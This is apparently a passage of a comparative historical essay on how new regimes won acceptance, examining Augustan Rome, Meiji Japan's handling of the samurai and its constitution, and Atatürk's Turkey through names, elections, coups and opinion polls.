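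When Augustus died, 44 years after Actium, an estimated 7 per cent of adults had been adults at the battle. This estimate, based on Frier's life table, assumes that adulthood began at 20, so anyone who had been an adult at Actium was at least 64. It also assumes that the population was neither growing nor shrinking and that nobody migrated, which makes the number of people alive at each age proportional to the years lived at that age. In the table, 45,734 of every 100,000 girls reach 20 and live another 31.3 years on average, for a total of about 1,431,000 years of adult life. About 13,100 reach 64 and live another 8.8 years on average, for a total of 115,000 years, or 8 per cent of the adult years. The same calculation for men gives 6 per cent.

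| Assumption | Share of adults in AD 14 |
|---|---|
| Adult at Actium, as above | 7% |
| The same, with adulthood at 15 | 10% |
| The same, with the population growing 0.5% a year | 6% |
| The same, with life expectancy at birth of 21 | 5% |
| Adult before Caesar's civil war began in 49 BC | 0.2% |

The growth rate roughly matches Augustus's own census totals, which rose from 4,063,000 citizens in 28 BC to 4,937,000 in AD 14, though some of the increase came from freed slaves and grants of citizenship. The result from the harsher life table, also Frier's, is approximate because richardcarrier.info's *Estimated Life Expectancy in the Ancient World* reproduces the table in rounded figures. The civil wars probably lowered the true share a little further by killing many men born before 51 BC.

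Tacitus was right on any of these assumptions, and if "the republic" means the period before Caesar's civil war, only about one adult in 500 had lived under it as an adult. The loss of people who remembered the republic may have helped to preserve support for one-man rule, but it came too late to have created it. Crowds were already demanding that Augustus take more power in 22 BC, when, by the same table, about 72 per cent of adults had been adults at the time of Actium.

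### The failed restoration of AD 41

On 24 January AD 41 officers of the praetorian guard, the emperor's household troops, murdered Augustus's great-grandson Caligula, who had no adult son to succeed him. Josephus's *Jewish Antiquities*, written about fifty years later, gives the fullest account. The consuls called the Senate together, and one of them, Sentius Saturninus, gave a speech praising liberty. Josephus adds that Sentius was still wearing a ring with Caligula's portrait, and that another senator pulled it off his finger. Cassius Chaerea, the leading assassin, asked the consuls for the night's watchword, and they gave him "liberty". The city's police troops held the Forum and the Capitol for the Senate.

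Meanwhile soldiers of the guard found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding in the palace and carried him off to their camp. By the next morning only about 100 senators were willing to meet, and some of those wanted to be emperor themselves. The biographer Suetonius says the crowd around the building called for a single ruler and named Claudius. The Senate's troops then defected to him, and the senators gave in. Claudius executed Chaerea and a few others and pardoned most of the rest.

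These events make it unusually easy to distinguish support for the regime from support for the ruler. Many Romans hated Caligula, yet when his death left the position of emperor vacant, there was little popular support for the Republic. According to Josephus, the people saw the emperors as a curb on the senators' greed and hoped that Claudius would save them from another civil war. Wiseman gives a similar explanation for why they had empowered Augustus. The senators who wanted the Republic back had never lived under it, so generational replacement had not ended the wish for it among those who stood to gain most from its return.

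The army's role makes the evidence much harder to interpret. The guard existed to protect an emperor and would have had little purpose under a republic. Claudius also promised each guardsman 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. Several thousand armed men already supported him by the time the crowd called for him, so some people may have just joined the winning side. Others may have favoured the Republic but waited for somebody else to act first. Josephus reports that a few weeks later, at a festival of the dead, many Romans made offerings to Chaerea and asked him to forgive their ingratitude. The failed restoration is fairly good evidence that most people outside the Senate would not take risks for the Republic, but much weaker evidence that they thought an emperor had a right to rule.

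### Whether republican forms limited any emperor

The emperors kept nearly all the republican offices, but Cassius Dio thought that they ran everything as they wished. He writes that their republican titles allowed them to raise troops and money, make war and peace, remove men from the Senate, cancel the acts of other officials and put senators to death inside the city. He says emperors took these titles to appear to have only the power that others had granted them.

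Republican forms did affect how a careful emperor behaved. Augustus avoided the titles of king and dictator, and he came to court to testify when a governor claimed to have fought a war with his approval. Many jurors still voted to acquit the governor. This restraint probably mattered most to the nobles, who had revered the Republic and could still win a consulship. It cannot explain the support of the crowds in 22 BC, because they wanted to make Augustus dictator and he refused.

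None of this amounted to constitutionalization, since nobody could make an emperor obey. Rome had nothing like the 25 barons whom Magna Carta allowed to seize King John's castles. The Senate came closest in AD 68, when it declared Nero a public enemy and he killed himself, but by then several provincial commanders had rebelled and his guard had deserted him. Rome had four emperors the next year and another civil war. The last of the four was Vespasian, whose troops had already captured Rome when a law gave him his powers. Aske Damtoft Poulsen describes this law as the Senate "formally awarding omnipotence", with the popular assembly playing only a perfunctory part.

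## Japan after 1868: the evidence of budgets, offices and rebellions

The men who took over Japan in January 1868 said they were restoring the emperor's rule, much as Augustus said he had restored the Republic. Within nine years they had abolished the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class to which most of them belonged. Their government left budgets, staff counts and bond records, so historians can trace in some detail what the old elite lost and got in return. It is much harder to tell whether the other 95 per cent of the population accepted the new order.

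### A coup in the emperor's name

From 1603 the Tokugawa family ruled Japan as shoguns, military rulers formally appointed by an emperor who had almost no power. Under the shogun, 250 to 300 lords, called daimyo, governed their own domains with their own samurai. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada 2021) explains why the challenge to this system came from Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains in the south-west. Both had grown rich through trade (in Satsuma's case, sugar and some smuggling) and could afford Western weapons. Low-ranking samurai did much of the policy-making there but could not hold the rank to match. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate accepted treaties that took away Japan's control over its tariffs and exempted Westerners from its courts, which many samurai saw as defeatism.

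Late in 1867 the shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, tried to forestall his opponents by handing his governing powers back to the emperor. He and several other lords expected to run the country together through a council under the court. Activists from Satsuma and Chōshū wanted to remove him from power altogether. On 3 January 1868 their allies' troops seized the gates of the palace in Kyoto, and the emperor, who was 15, proclaimed the restoration of imperial rule.

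Using the emperor's title helped the anti-Tokugawa side almost at once. When fighting began later that month, its army, the smaller of the two, raised the emperor's banner, and two domains that Yoshinobu had counted on turned against him. He fled and later surrendered. Some northern domains fought on into the autumn, and the last Tokugawa loyalists held out until 1869, but the northerners also professed loyalty to the emperor and said they were fighting the Satsuma and Chōshū men around him. The lords and samurai were therefore fighting over who could act in the emperor's name, and hardly any of them disputed his title.

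In 1869 officials issued a proclamation to the people of the conquered north explaining that the emperor was descended from the sun goddess. The officials evidently did not expect villagers to know this already, or to obey because of it.

### How the lords gave up their domains

In 1871 the new government abolished the domains and replaced the lords with governors sent from Tokyo. Its leaders expected resistance, so before the announcement they put soldiers from the domains of Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa under central command. They also let the lords keep their private assets, gave them pensions and admitted them to a new national peerage.

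All the lords complied. According to Yamada, more than three quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three years' revenue. Many lords were glad to give up the job. Only Shimazu Hisamitsu, who controlled Satsuma and felt that his own servants had betrayed him, complained openly. The government made him a cabinet adviser to keep him quiet.

The lords had three reasons to comply: soldiers, debt relief and honours. Their compliance cannot show which mattered most, but it does show that a new regime can sometimes remove an old elite easily if the elite's position has already become a burden. William I, by contrast, ended up destroying the English earls, whose estates were worth keeping.

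### What a samurai household lost

The government had also taken over the hereditary stipends that the domains had paid their samurai. Yamada puts these at more than 30 per cent of annual state spending, for a class of about 400,000 households. From 1873 the government invited samurai to exchange their stipends for cash and bonds, and taxed those who declined. Only about a third accepted. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and paid entirely in bonds.

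Basco and Tang, in *The Samurai Bond*, report that losses reached 75 per cent of the original stipend. That figure applies only to stipends above 70,000 yen a year, which in practice meant those of great lords. The government set each bond at between five and fourteen times the yearly stipend, with the lowest multiples and interest rates for the richest. A lord with 80,000 yen a year received a bond for 400,000 yen, five times his stipend. At 5 per cent interest it paid him 20,000 yen a year, so he lost 60,000 yen a year, or 75 per cent. A poor samurai with 24 yen a year received a bond for 336 yen, fourteen times his stipend. At 7 per cent interest it paid him 23.52 yen a year, so he lost about 2 per cent.

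On paper, the conversion was progressive, and the poorest hardly suffered. But their stipends were already tiny, and the government and the domains had cut stipends heavily since 1868. Basco and Tang's figures imply that the yearly cost of paying the samurai fell 63 per cent, from 34.6 million yen before the Restoration to 12.8 million after the conversion. Prices also rose in the late 1870s while the interest on the bonds stayed fixed. A samurai who sold a 7 per cent bond when bond prices were lowest would have got less than two thirds of its face value.

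Most samurai households could not live on the interest. Four major revolts broke out within a year. The last and largest began in Satsuma in 1877, when more than 30,000 former samurai took up arms under Saigō Takamori, one of the leaders of the Restoration. *Breaking through the ethnic growth trap* (Jha 2025) reports that the government mobilized 68,000 troops against them and spent 42 million yen, about 80 per cent of its budget. The government won by September.

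### Redeployment or buying off?

Even if each of the 30,000 rebels came from a different household, more than nine in ten samurai households had nobody in Saigō's army. Yamada's explanation is that the regime had already found work for the people most capable of leading a revolt. He calls this "elite redeployment" and distinguishes it from ordinary co-optation, in which a ruler typically lets members of an elite go on collecting income for doing little, using up money and posts that the state needs for other things. Japan's leaders instead took the old income away and then selectively offered new positions to those with skills or capital. They had first broken up the ties between lords and retainers so that the people they hired could not easily act together.

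Yamada cites estimates that the new state took in about 30 per cent of former samurai and that they initially held nearly 80 per cent of public posts. Even officials of the fallen shogunate returned to Tokyo to fill junior and middle-ranking jobs. Other former samurai opened schools. Japan had 677 private middle schools and 107 public ones in 1879, and former samurai owned many of the private ones until the state absorbed them. The government also lent money to samurai who wanted to start businesses. Of 342 such projects in one survey, 46 per cent did well financially, 19 per cent did badly and the rest had mixed results. By another estimate, more than half of samurai households eventually had an income from the state or from commerce.

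These figures make it very likely that jobs mattered, but much of what Yamada describes is also elite co-optation. The offices were distinctive because they involved useful work. That helps to explain Japan's economic growth more than it explains the samurai's loyalty, because a man with a salary to lose has much the same reason to stay quiet whether or not his job is productive.

The leadership of the revolts also fits the argument badly. Saigō had been one of the most powerful men in the government until he resigned in 1873. Etō Shimpei, who led a rising in Saga in 1874, had been justice minister, and Maebara Issei, who led one in Chōshū in 1876, had also held high office. All three rebelled even though the regime had given them as good a position as it could offer. The samurai of the defeated north-east had more reason to hate the new government and received fewer of its top posts, but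 they stayed mostly quiet after 1869, and some even joined the police units that fought Satsuma. Disappointed men from the winning side were more dangerous to the government than those it had defeated, perhaps because they still had arms and confidence, or because they thought the government owed them something.

Yamada's argument holds up better for the followers than for the leaders. Saigō found many recruits in Satsuma but few elsewhere, and Yamada also credits the old divisions between domains, which kept the rebels from coordinating. The government's conscripts showed in 1877 that they could beat the best warriors in the country. This left former samurai who failed to find work with no obvious way to resist, so their silence is poor evidence that they accepted the government.

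### Bonds, banks and the end of the revolts

The economists Saumitra Jha, Kris Mitchener and Masanori Takashima argue instead that the bonds kept the peace by giving samurai a financial stake in it. According to Jha, the government banned the resale of the bonds because it feared samurai would sell them too cheaply, but it let samurai exchange them for shares in new national banks. Each bank had to raise 80 per cent of its capital in government bonds. The other 20 per cent was in currency and could come from commoners. Samurai shareholders therefore made money when local merchants repaid their loans, and lost money if fighting ruined those merchants.

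The researchers distinguish between local violence by individual samurai and an attempt by a whole domain to break away. The local banks dealt with the first threat. To counter the second, the government set up the Fifteenth National Bank in 1877 for the former lords and court nobles. The bank lent the government money to fight Saigō and later invested in railways, which would be profitable only if the country stayed united. Its largest shareholder was Shimazu Tadayoshi, the former lord of Satsuma, with 767,300 yen in shares. Neither he nor his father Hisamitsu, who had complained loudly in 1871, took an active part in the rebellion led by Saigō, their former retainer.

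Jha reports that violent samurai revolts stopped after these reforms and that former samurai turned to peaceful protest, first for their own rights and then for constitutional government. He does not estimate how much of this change the banks caused, and told Singh (2026), in *Saumitra Jha On Using Finance To Build Social Cohesion*, that the research was ongoing.

The timing is a problem for the local half of the argument. By Jha's own account, the samurai received their bonds from 1878, after Saigō was dead and his army destroyed. There were only six or seven national banks in 1876 and about 150 two or three years later, so most opened too late to have kept anyone out of the rebellion. The banks may have helped prevent another rebellion, but the memory of the defeat may also have helped.

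Few samurai owned bank shares. Jha reports that 310,971 ex-samurai received bonds, but that only 29,360 ex-samurai and nobles held bank stock in 1878, so fewer than one bondholder in ten was a shareholder. Their stock was worth about 30.6 million yen. The Fifteenth Bank, owned by a few hundred noble families, had a capital of 17.8 million yen, which suggests that those families held more than half of the stock. Basco and Tang find that only 27 per cent of the bonds by value went into national banks. They put the total value of the bonds at 174 million yen, while Jha, following an older study, puts it at 113 million. The evidence that money bought peace is therefore strongest for the lords, who had invested heavily before the outcome of the rebellion was known.

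A better test would compare the number of riots in towns where samurai held many bonds or bank shares with the number in similar towns where they held few. Bond holdings ranged from 0.14 yen per inhabitant in Yamanashi prefecture to more than 40 in Tokyo. Basco and Tang used this variation to study incomes rather than riots, comparing prefectures between 1874 and 1940. They found that where bond values were high and railways had arrived, services grew faster and farming more slowly, but the overall effect on growth in the average prefecture was about zero. If samurai bonds made people accept the government, they probably didn't do so by making whole regions richer.

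### The other 95 per cent

None of these studies can show what commoners thought, because Yamada follows lords, samurai and landlords, and Jha and his colleagues follow bondholders. A farmer in 1877 had no stipend to lose, and his reasons to accept or reject the government were taxes, the army and the price of rice.

Commoners' first reactions were often hostile. In 1873 the government introduced conscription for men of every class. An official notice had described military service as a "blood tax", and in parts of western Japan a rumour spread that officials would literally take young men's blood. Villagers rioted, burned schools and attacked members of outcaste communities, whom the government had recently declared equal to other commoners. Legal avoidance was more common than rioting. The law exempted household heads, heirs and anyone who could pay a large fee, and families arranged adoptions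 to turn younger sons into heirs. In the later 1870s the great majority of men of call-up age escaped service. This suggests, at least, that few commoners yet felt obliged to send their sons to serve this government.

The land tax caused the most trouble. From 1873 landowners owed 3 per cent of the assessed value of their land each year, in cash, whatever the harvest. After large riots in late 1876 the government cut the rate to 2.5 per cent, and in a popular verse the credit went to the farmers' bamboo spears. Yamada connects the cut to the samurai revolts, because the government feared that landlords might support the rebels. The riots and the revolts probably both contributed. The cut placated landowners, and secure property rights and later seats on local councils gave the richer ones further reasons to support the government.

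Tenants and small farmers paid for much of this settlement. In the early 1880s the finance minister, Matsukata Masayoshi, ended inflation by withdrawing 36 per cent of the paper money in circulation. Jha points out that this shifted wealth from debtors, who were mainly farmers, to bondholders, who were mainly samurai. There were 108,850 bankruptcies in 1885. In November 1884 several thousand indebted farmers rose in Chichibu, north-west of Tokyo, and the army put them down. Matsukata's policy made samurai bonds worth keeping but helped to drive some commoners into revolt, which a study of bondholders alone would miss.

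The Freedom and People's Rights Movement channelled some of this discontent into politics. It began in 1874, when Itagaki Taisuke, a samurai from Tosa who had left the government with Saigō, petitioned for an elected assembly. Wealthy farmers, teachers and villagers joined, and some local groups drafted their own constitutions. By 1881 more than 200,000 people had signed petitions. The government restricted newspapers and meetings, but that October the emperor promised a national assembly by 1890.

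Few of the petitioners wanted to remove the emperor. They objected to a small group from Satsuma and Chōshū ruling in his name, and many of them appealed to the new government's 1868 promise to decide matters by public discussion. They seem to have accepted the dynasty but rejected the men in charge. However, nobody could safely call for a republic, so prudent people would have said the same thing whatever they believed.

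Schools taught the next generation to revere the emperor. According to Yamada, teachers used translated Western textbooks in the 1870s, but in the 1880s schools shifted their emphasis to Confucian morals and to repaying the nation, which the emperor symbolized. Many teachers were former samurai, who passed on their class's ethic of loyalty to commoners' children. From 1890 pupils also learned the Imperial Rescript on Education, in which the emperor told them to offer themselves to the state in an emergency. Yamada puts primary enrolment at 95 per cent by 1900.

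By then young men were volunteering and dying in the emperor's wars in numbers that would have been hard to imagine in 1873. Pupils born after 1880 differed from their parents in schooling as well as in memory, and they had also seen Japan defeat China in 1895, so the passing of generations may not explain the change by itself. Japanese rule in Korea never won acceptance despite similar lessons there, so teaching probably worked best where it agreed with what children heard at home.

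### A constitution that bound the cabinet but not the army

The emperor granted a constitution in February 1889 as a gift to his subjects. Itō Hirobumi, a former low-ranking samurai from Chōshū, had drafted it in secret with a few colleagues. The constitution placed sovereignty in the emperor and created a parliament, the Diet, with a house of peers and an elected lower house. Only men over 25 who paid at least 15 yen a year in direct national taxes, about 1 per cent of the population, could vote.

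Unlike the Roman consulships under the emperors, the Diet had real power, because the government needed its consent for new taxes and for any increase in the budget. If the Diet refused a budget, ministers could only reuse the previous year's, which was little help to a government that was building a navy. Opposition parties won the first election in 1890 and forced the cabinet to accept a cut of about 6.5 million yen, or 8 per cent of its proposed spending. In 1892 the government used police and hired thugs to influence an election, and at least two dozen people died. It still failed to win a majority, and the founders grudgingly accepted that they had lost under their own rules.

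This constitutionalization was real but limited, and former opponents responded to it. Itagaki, who had spent years attacking the government from outside, became home minister in 1896. In early 1913 crowds surrounded the Diet under the slogan of protecting constitutional government, and Prime Minister Katsura Taro resigned. Most people in the crowds could not vote, but by then some commoners had come to treat the constitution as theirs and to hold ministers to it. Most men got the vote in 1925, and party leaders headed the cabinet for most of the period from 1918 to 1932.

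Samurai revolts had ended twelve years before the constitution, so the constitution cannot explain why they stopped. It may have been partly a response to the peaceful opposition that replaced them. The early Diets fought the cabinet bitterly until 1894, when war with China did more for unity than any of the constitution's tax clauses, and the same parties voted unanimously for the war budget.

The constitution left the armed forces largely outside these limits. The emperor commanded the army and navy, and the chiefs of staff reported directly to him, not through the cabinet. From 1900 the army and navy ministers had to be serving officers, so either service could bring down a government by refusing to supply a minister. The army did this in December 1912, after the cabinet refused to pay for two new divisions. The army minister resigned, the army would not supply a successor, and the cabinet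 fell. The rule was relaxed in 1913 and restored in 1936. Only the emperor could formally overrule the commanders, and by custom he seldom acted against the advice he was given.

This gap mattered less while the founders lived, because the same small group of old colleagues ran both the cabinet and the armed forces and could settle disputes in private. No later group had that control over both. In September 1931 officers in Manchuria staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to occupy the region, and the cabinet could not stop them. In May 1932 naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and party cabinets ended with his death.

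The Meiji regime fell because it lost a war, and foreign armies replaced it. A new constitution, which took effect in 1947 under the American-led occupation, moved sovereignty to the people, reduced the emperor to a symbol, abolished the peerage and renounced war. In a newspaper poll of 2,000 educated Japanese in May 1946, 85 per cent supported keeping the emperor in this role. No serious movement arose to restore the 1889 constitution or the independence of the armed forces. Occupation troops and censorship made such a movement difficult at first, but none arose after the occupation ended in April 1952 either, although many American troops stayed under a security treaty. Most Japanese seem to have accepted the emperor much more deeply than the regime the men of 1868 built around him.

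## Turkey under and after Atatürk: the evidence of names, elections and memory

Japan's new rulers kept the emperor they claimed to be restoring. The government of Mustafa Kemal, the Ottoman general who later took the surname Atatürk, first said it was fighting to free the sultan, but within four years it had abolished the sultanate and expelled the whole dynasty. For Turkey there is also evidence that the older cases lack, including millions of birth records, a free election that the founding party lost, and opinion polls.

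### From rival government to republic

After the Ottoman Empire's defeat in the First World War, Allied troops occupied Istanbul, and in May 1919 a Greek army landed at İzmir. The sultan's government sent Kemal to Anatolia as an army inspector, but he organized resistance there. In April 1920 he and his supporters opened an assembly in Ankara. It promised to rescue the sultan, who was also caliph (the titular leader of Sunni Muslims), from foreign captivity. The sultan did not want this help, and his chief religious official ruled that Muslims had a duty to kill the rebels. An Istanbul court sentenced Kemal to death. The mufti of Ankara and many of his colleagues replied that a ruling made under enemy occupation was not binding. Several districts rebelled against Ankara that year, and so many of its soldiers deserted that the assembly set up special tribunals to try them.

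The sultan's position then weakened in August 1920, when his government signed the Treaty of Sèvres, which would have broken up much of Anatolia. It weakened further when Ankara, which rejected the treaty, stopped the Greek advance in 1921 and drove the Greeks out in September 1922. When the Allies invited both governments to a peace conference, the assembly abolished the sultanate on 1 November 1922. Kemal later recalled telling a hesitant committee that nations take sovereignty by force, and that some heads might roll if its members objected. The last sultan left on a British warship.

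On 29 October 1923, the assembly proclaimed a republic and elected Kemal its first president (Eurozine, *100 years of republicanism*, 2023). All 158 deputies who voted were in favour, but more than 100 were absent. In March 1924, the assembly abolished the caliphate.

Kemal had a standing that most coup leaders lack, because he had defeated an invading army while the sultan's ministers were signing away territory. The assembly had already given him the title Gazi, meaning a victorious fighter for Islam. Pious villagers, whom nobody had asked about a secular republic during the war, could therefore honour him without wanting one.

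Some of the republic's later acceptance also came from a change in who lived in the country, since many of the people least likely to accept a Turkish national state were dead or gone. *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building* (Assouad, 2021) cites census figures showing that Christians fell from 20 per cent of the population in 1914 to 2 per cent in 1927, after the Armenian genocide and a compulsory exchange of populations with Greece.

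### The emergency law and one-party rule

Kemalism, the republic's founding ideology, was meant to replace Islam with Turkish nationalism as what Demiriz's *Kemalism* calls the "social glue". Islam had been the main bond between Turks and Kurds. In February 1925 Sheikh Said, the leader of a Sufi order, led a revolt in the mainly Kurdish east. The Human Rights Foundation's *The Survival of Kurdish Identity in Turkey* puts his force at 15,000 and says the rebels wanted to establish Islamic law. Historians still disagree about whether the revolt was mainly religious or mainly Kurdish nationalist.

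In March the assembly passed a Law on the Maintenance of Order, which let the government close any organization or newspaper it considered a threat. Tribunals hanged Sheikh Said and dozens of his followers. The government also used the law to close the only opposition party, which several of Kemal's wartime generals had founded a few months earlier. The tribunals had executed several hundred people by the time the law lapsed in 1929. More Kurdish revolts followed, and in 1937 and 1938 the army killed thousands of civilians in the Dersim region.

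In August 1930 Kemal encouraged a friend, Fethi Okyar, to found a loyal opposition party. When Okyar visited İzmir, huge crowds turned out to complain about taxes and local officials. He dissolved the party after three months, when he was clearly drifting into a contest with Kemal himself. The crowds had cheered an opposition leader who professed complete loyalty to Kemal, so they may have disliked the ruling party more than its founder. Open dissent was rare after that, but it was also dangerous, so its rarity is weak evidence of what people believed.

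### What parents named their children

Assouad looks for the new regime's influence in the first names that parents chose for their children. From 1934 the government tried to replace Arabic and Persian words with "Pure Turkish" ones, which scholars had invented or collected from village speech. Most Turkish first names are also ordinary words. Assouad compiled more than 13,000 Pure Turkish words from the booklets and newspapers of the 1930s and matched them to the first names of 15 million people born between 1920 and 1950. The matching is imperfect. For example, she gives Gülsüm as a typical Pure Turkish name, although it comes from the Arabic name of one of Muhammad's daughters.

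Between 1923 and 1938 Atatürk toured the country to promote his reforms. He visited 167 towns, more than a quarter of the total, in 154 of what are now 973 districts. Assouad asks whether Pure Turkish names became more common after his first visit. In simplified form, her model is

share of Pure Turkish names = *β* × *V* + district effect + year effect + controls

where *V* is 1 in a district from his first visit onwards and 0 otherwise. The district effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national trends. If the share rose by 2 points in visited districts and by 1.55 points elsewhere, *β* would be 0.45 points.

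The increase she found was about 7 per cent on a starting share of roughly 6.4 per cent. But Atatürk tended to choose large, well-connected and mostly Turkish towns, where the new names might have spread faster anyway. She therefore dropped the start and end points of every journey and, among the 272 districts along his routes, compared the 92 where he stopped with those he only passed through. The two groups had similar populations, literacy and road links, and the effect was slightly larger, at 0.56 percentage points or 10 per cent. Before the visits, names had followed the same trend in visited and unvisited districts. The result also held when she counted only babies whose fathers came from the same district, so migration probably does not explain it.

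The effect appeared about five years after a visit, reached almost 1.5 percentage points (about one extra baby in 67) after fifteen years, and had disappeared by twenty-five. Because the records stop in 1950, only districts he had visited by 1925 can be followed for the full twenty-five years. The gap may have closed because other districts caught up, in which case the visits sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

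Atatürk's visits seem to have worked largely through local elites. On the 122 first visits for which Assouad could establish what Atatürk did, he met only local notables on 32, only crowds on 39 and both on 51. Among places along his routes, the effect was larger where he had met notables, but the difference is unclear in the full sample. The effect was also larger in places with high literacy or near a former Turkish Hearth, a type of nationalist club dating from Ottoman times. Visited places were more likely to get a People's House, a cultural centre run by his Republican People's Party (CHP). Pure Turkish names became still more common after a House opened, but only in districts he had visited.

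Assouad calls this elite co-optation, but it may be closer to mobilizing people who already agreed with Atatürk, since members of a nationalist club needed little persuading. His charisma may not have mattered much. *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building*, an earlier version of the study, reported that he was more effective than his prime minister, İsmet İnönü, who made similar tours. In the 2021 version, the two men's effects are too close to tell apart statistically.

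Assouad warns that parents could choose a Pure Turkish name out of sincere belief, fear, or an expectation that the regime would last and reward its supporters. Fear is unlikely to be the main reason among Turks, because the law required new surnames but not new first names. Belief and ambition are much harder to separate, since an official who gave his son such a name may have admired Atatürk, wanted a promotion, or both. In Kurdish areas, Pure Turkish names became more common soon after a visit by Atatürk and then fell back. In *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building*, a shorter summary, Assouad (2023) interprets this as a sign of fear. Kurdish names did not decline after the visits, and they rose by 0.09 points, or 8 per cent, after a People's House opened, which she interprets as a backlash.

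The names are therefore decent evidence that educated Turks in the towns were adopting the new national identity, or at least expected it to last, but they are weak evidence about everyone else. Assouad notes in the summary that the reforms barely reached the countryside, where four fifths of the population lived.

### The founding party loses an election

Rural voters gained a choice of parties after the Second World War. İnönü, president since Atatürk's death in 1938, allowed opposition parties from 1945. Four former CHP members founded the Democrat Party, led by Celâl Bayar, Atatürk's last prime minister. The CHP won the 1946 election with the help of fraud. For the election of 14 May 1950, parliament introduced a secret ballot and put judges in charge of the count. The Democrats won about 53 per cent of the vote and more than 400 of the 487 seats, against about 40 per cent and 69 seats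 for the CHP, and İnönü handed over power.

The Democrats soon allowed mosques to give the call to prayer in Arabic again, which the one-party state had banned, and in 1951 they closed the People's Houses. But they kept the republic, the secular civil code and the Latin alphabet, and in 1953 they moved Atatürk's body to a vast new mausoleum in Ankara. A majority had voted out the party that founded the regime without trying to undo the regime. The republic's survival after the CHP lost power in 1950 suggests that it rested on more than the party's long rule.

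However, the law forbade campaigning to restore the sultanate, the men of the dynasty were still in exile, and all the main candidates were republicans, so voters who wanted a sultan or caliph back had nobody to vote for. The result is good evidence that most people would work within the republic, but weaker evidence that they preferred it.

İnönü's departure is also the clearest sign of constitutionalization in this case, because a ruling party lost under its own rules and accepted the loss. Some former enemies then turned to elections, and in 1957 a grandson of Sheikh Said entered parliament as a Democrat.

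Atatürk's standing has since come to depend even less on the CHP. In May 2026 a court ruling reinstated Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu as party leader. Turkish Minute's *Only 5 percent of CHP voters back Kılıçdaroğlu's return as party leader* (2026) reports a poll in which 52 per cent of respondents judged the ruling negatively and 11 per cent thought it right. By late October most of the party's supporters had left for a breakaway party, YENİ. The Levant Files' *Is This Turkey's New Political Map?* (2026) cites a poll that put YENİ at 30 per cent and the CHP at less than 2. On the anniversary of Atatürk's death that November, YENİ's leader called him "our unfading hope", according to Habertürk's *Özel, Atatürk'ü andı* (2026).

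### Coups in the founder's name

The army did not accept that elections settled who should govern. In May 1960 officers overthrew the Democrats, saying they were protecting Atatürk's republic, and the following year they had Prime Minister Adnan Menderes and two of his ministers hanged. Sheikh Said's grandson went to prison. The generals forced out another government in 1971 and seized power again in 1980. The new junta wrote Atatürk's principles into a new constitution and closed every political party, including the one Atatürk had founded. In 1997 the generals forced out a prime minister who belonged to an Islamist party, this time without using troops.

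These interventions are strong evidence that the Turkish state was not fully constitutionalized. As in Japan, the rules bound the cabinet but not the army. The officers could also always justify intervening, because a 1961 law gave the armed forces the duty of guarding the republic and they decided for themselves when it was in danger.

Voters repeatedly declined to endorse the army's choices. The Justice Party, which inherited the banned Democrats' supporters, won a majority of the vote in 1965. In 1983 the party the generals favoured came last of three. Many voters revered Atatürk, but people evidently did not think that speaking for him gave soldiers a right to rule.

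The plotters of the last coup attempt, in July 2016, called themselves the Peace at Home Council, after one of Atatürk's mottoes. The government blamed followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who were not Kemalists, so the name may have been a disguise. The name did not help them. Other army units and crowds of civilians resisted, and all the main parties condemned the coup. More than 200 people died. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose party has Islamist roots, then jailed many opponents and won much wider powers in a referendum. The army no longer stood above elected politicians, but the courts and parliament had not become much better at restraining the president.

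### What polls can show about Atatürk's standing

In July 1951, after members of a religious order had smashed statues of Atatürk, the Democrats passed a law that complicates measuring his popularity. It punishes publicly insulting his memory with one to three years in prison and damaging his monuments with up to five. A critical answer in a private interview is not a public insult, but a respondent who doesn't know the interviewer may not want to rely on that distinction. People therefore have a reason to hide criticism of him, a form of preference falsification.

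Some Turkish survey respondents hide their views. Interviewers for Kadir Has University's *Türkiye Sosyal-Siyasal Eğilimler Araştırması* (2017), a survey of political attitudes, noticed that people who had voted for the pro-Kurdish HDP tended to conceal it, although the party was legal. If people will hide a lawful vote, some will probably hide contempt for Atatürk. The law against insulting him should therefore inflate his ratings, most among pious and Kurdish respondents, who have the most reason to dislike him. The real differences between groups may be larger than polls show.

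This problem affects indirect questions less. Halpin, Werz and colleagues (2018), in *Is Turkey Experiencing a New Nationalism?*, analysed face-to-face interviews with 2,453 people in November 2017. Both camps claimed Atatürk, with 54 per cent agreeing that his political reforms were under assault and 51 per cent agreeing that Turkey under Erdoğan was fulfilling Atatürk's ideal of a strong and independent nation. The second figure may be too high because insulting the president is also a crime.

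In the same survey, 70 per cent wanted a secular state with no official religion, and 80 per cent said Islam was central to their own lives and to Turkish identity. At least half of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, so being religious does not generally mean rejecting the secular republic. But people may mean different things by "secular". The question described a state that lets everyone practise their faith, and Atatürk's state was more restrictive than that.

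Fewer people identify with Atatürk's ideology. Istanbul Bilgi University's *Dimensions of Polarization in Turkey* (2018) reports that 50 per cent of respondents would say "we" when talking about Atatürkists, compared with 56 per cent for religious people. Atatürk himself had admirers in several political camps, but in the Kadir Has survey, 89 per cent of those who called themselves republicans or Kemalists had voted for the CHP, 6 per cent for Erdoğan's party and none for the HDP.

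Erdoğan's own behaviour supports this reading. In November 2017 he paid tribute to Atatürk as the "Commander-in-Chief in the War of Independence", a gesture that Cohen Yanarocak calls surprising in *Erdoğan's U-turn on Atatürk Avenue*. The law required Erdoğan only to avoid insulting Atatürk. He had won elections for fifteen years without many Kemalist votes, and he apparently thought his supporters would welcome praise for Atatürk, at least as a general.

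Devout Turks are also more content with the state while a fellow devout Muslim leads it. Pew Research Center (2024) found that 69 per cent of Muslims who prayed five times a day trusted the national government, against 26 per cent of those who prayed less than weekly. The split was presumably reversed in Atatürk's time, since this kind of trust depends on who governs. Support for the form of government looks steadier. The Express Tribune, reporting on Pew's survey, says that 80 per cent favoured representative democracy, although two thirds were unhappy with how it worked in Turkey. But Atatürk's republic was a one-party state, so this support is for what the republic became after 1945.

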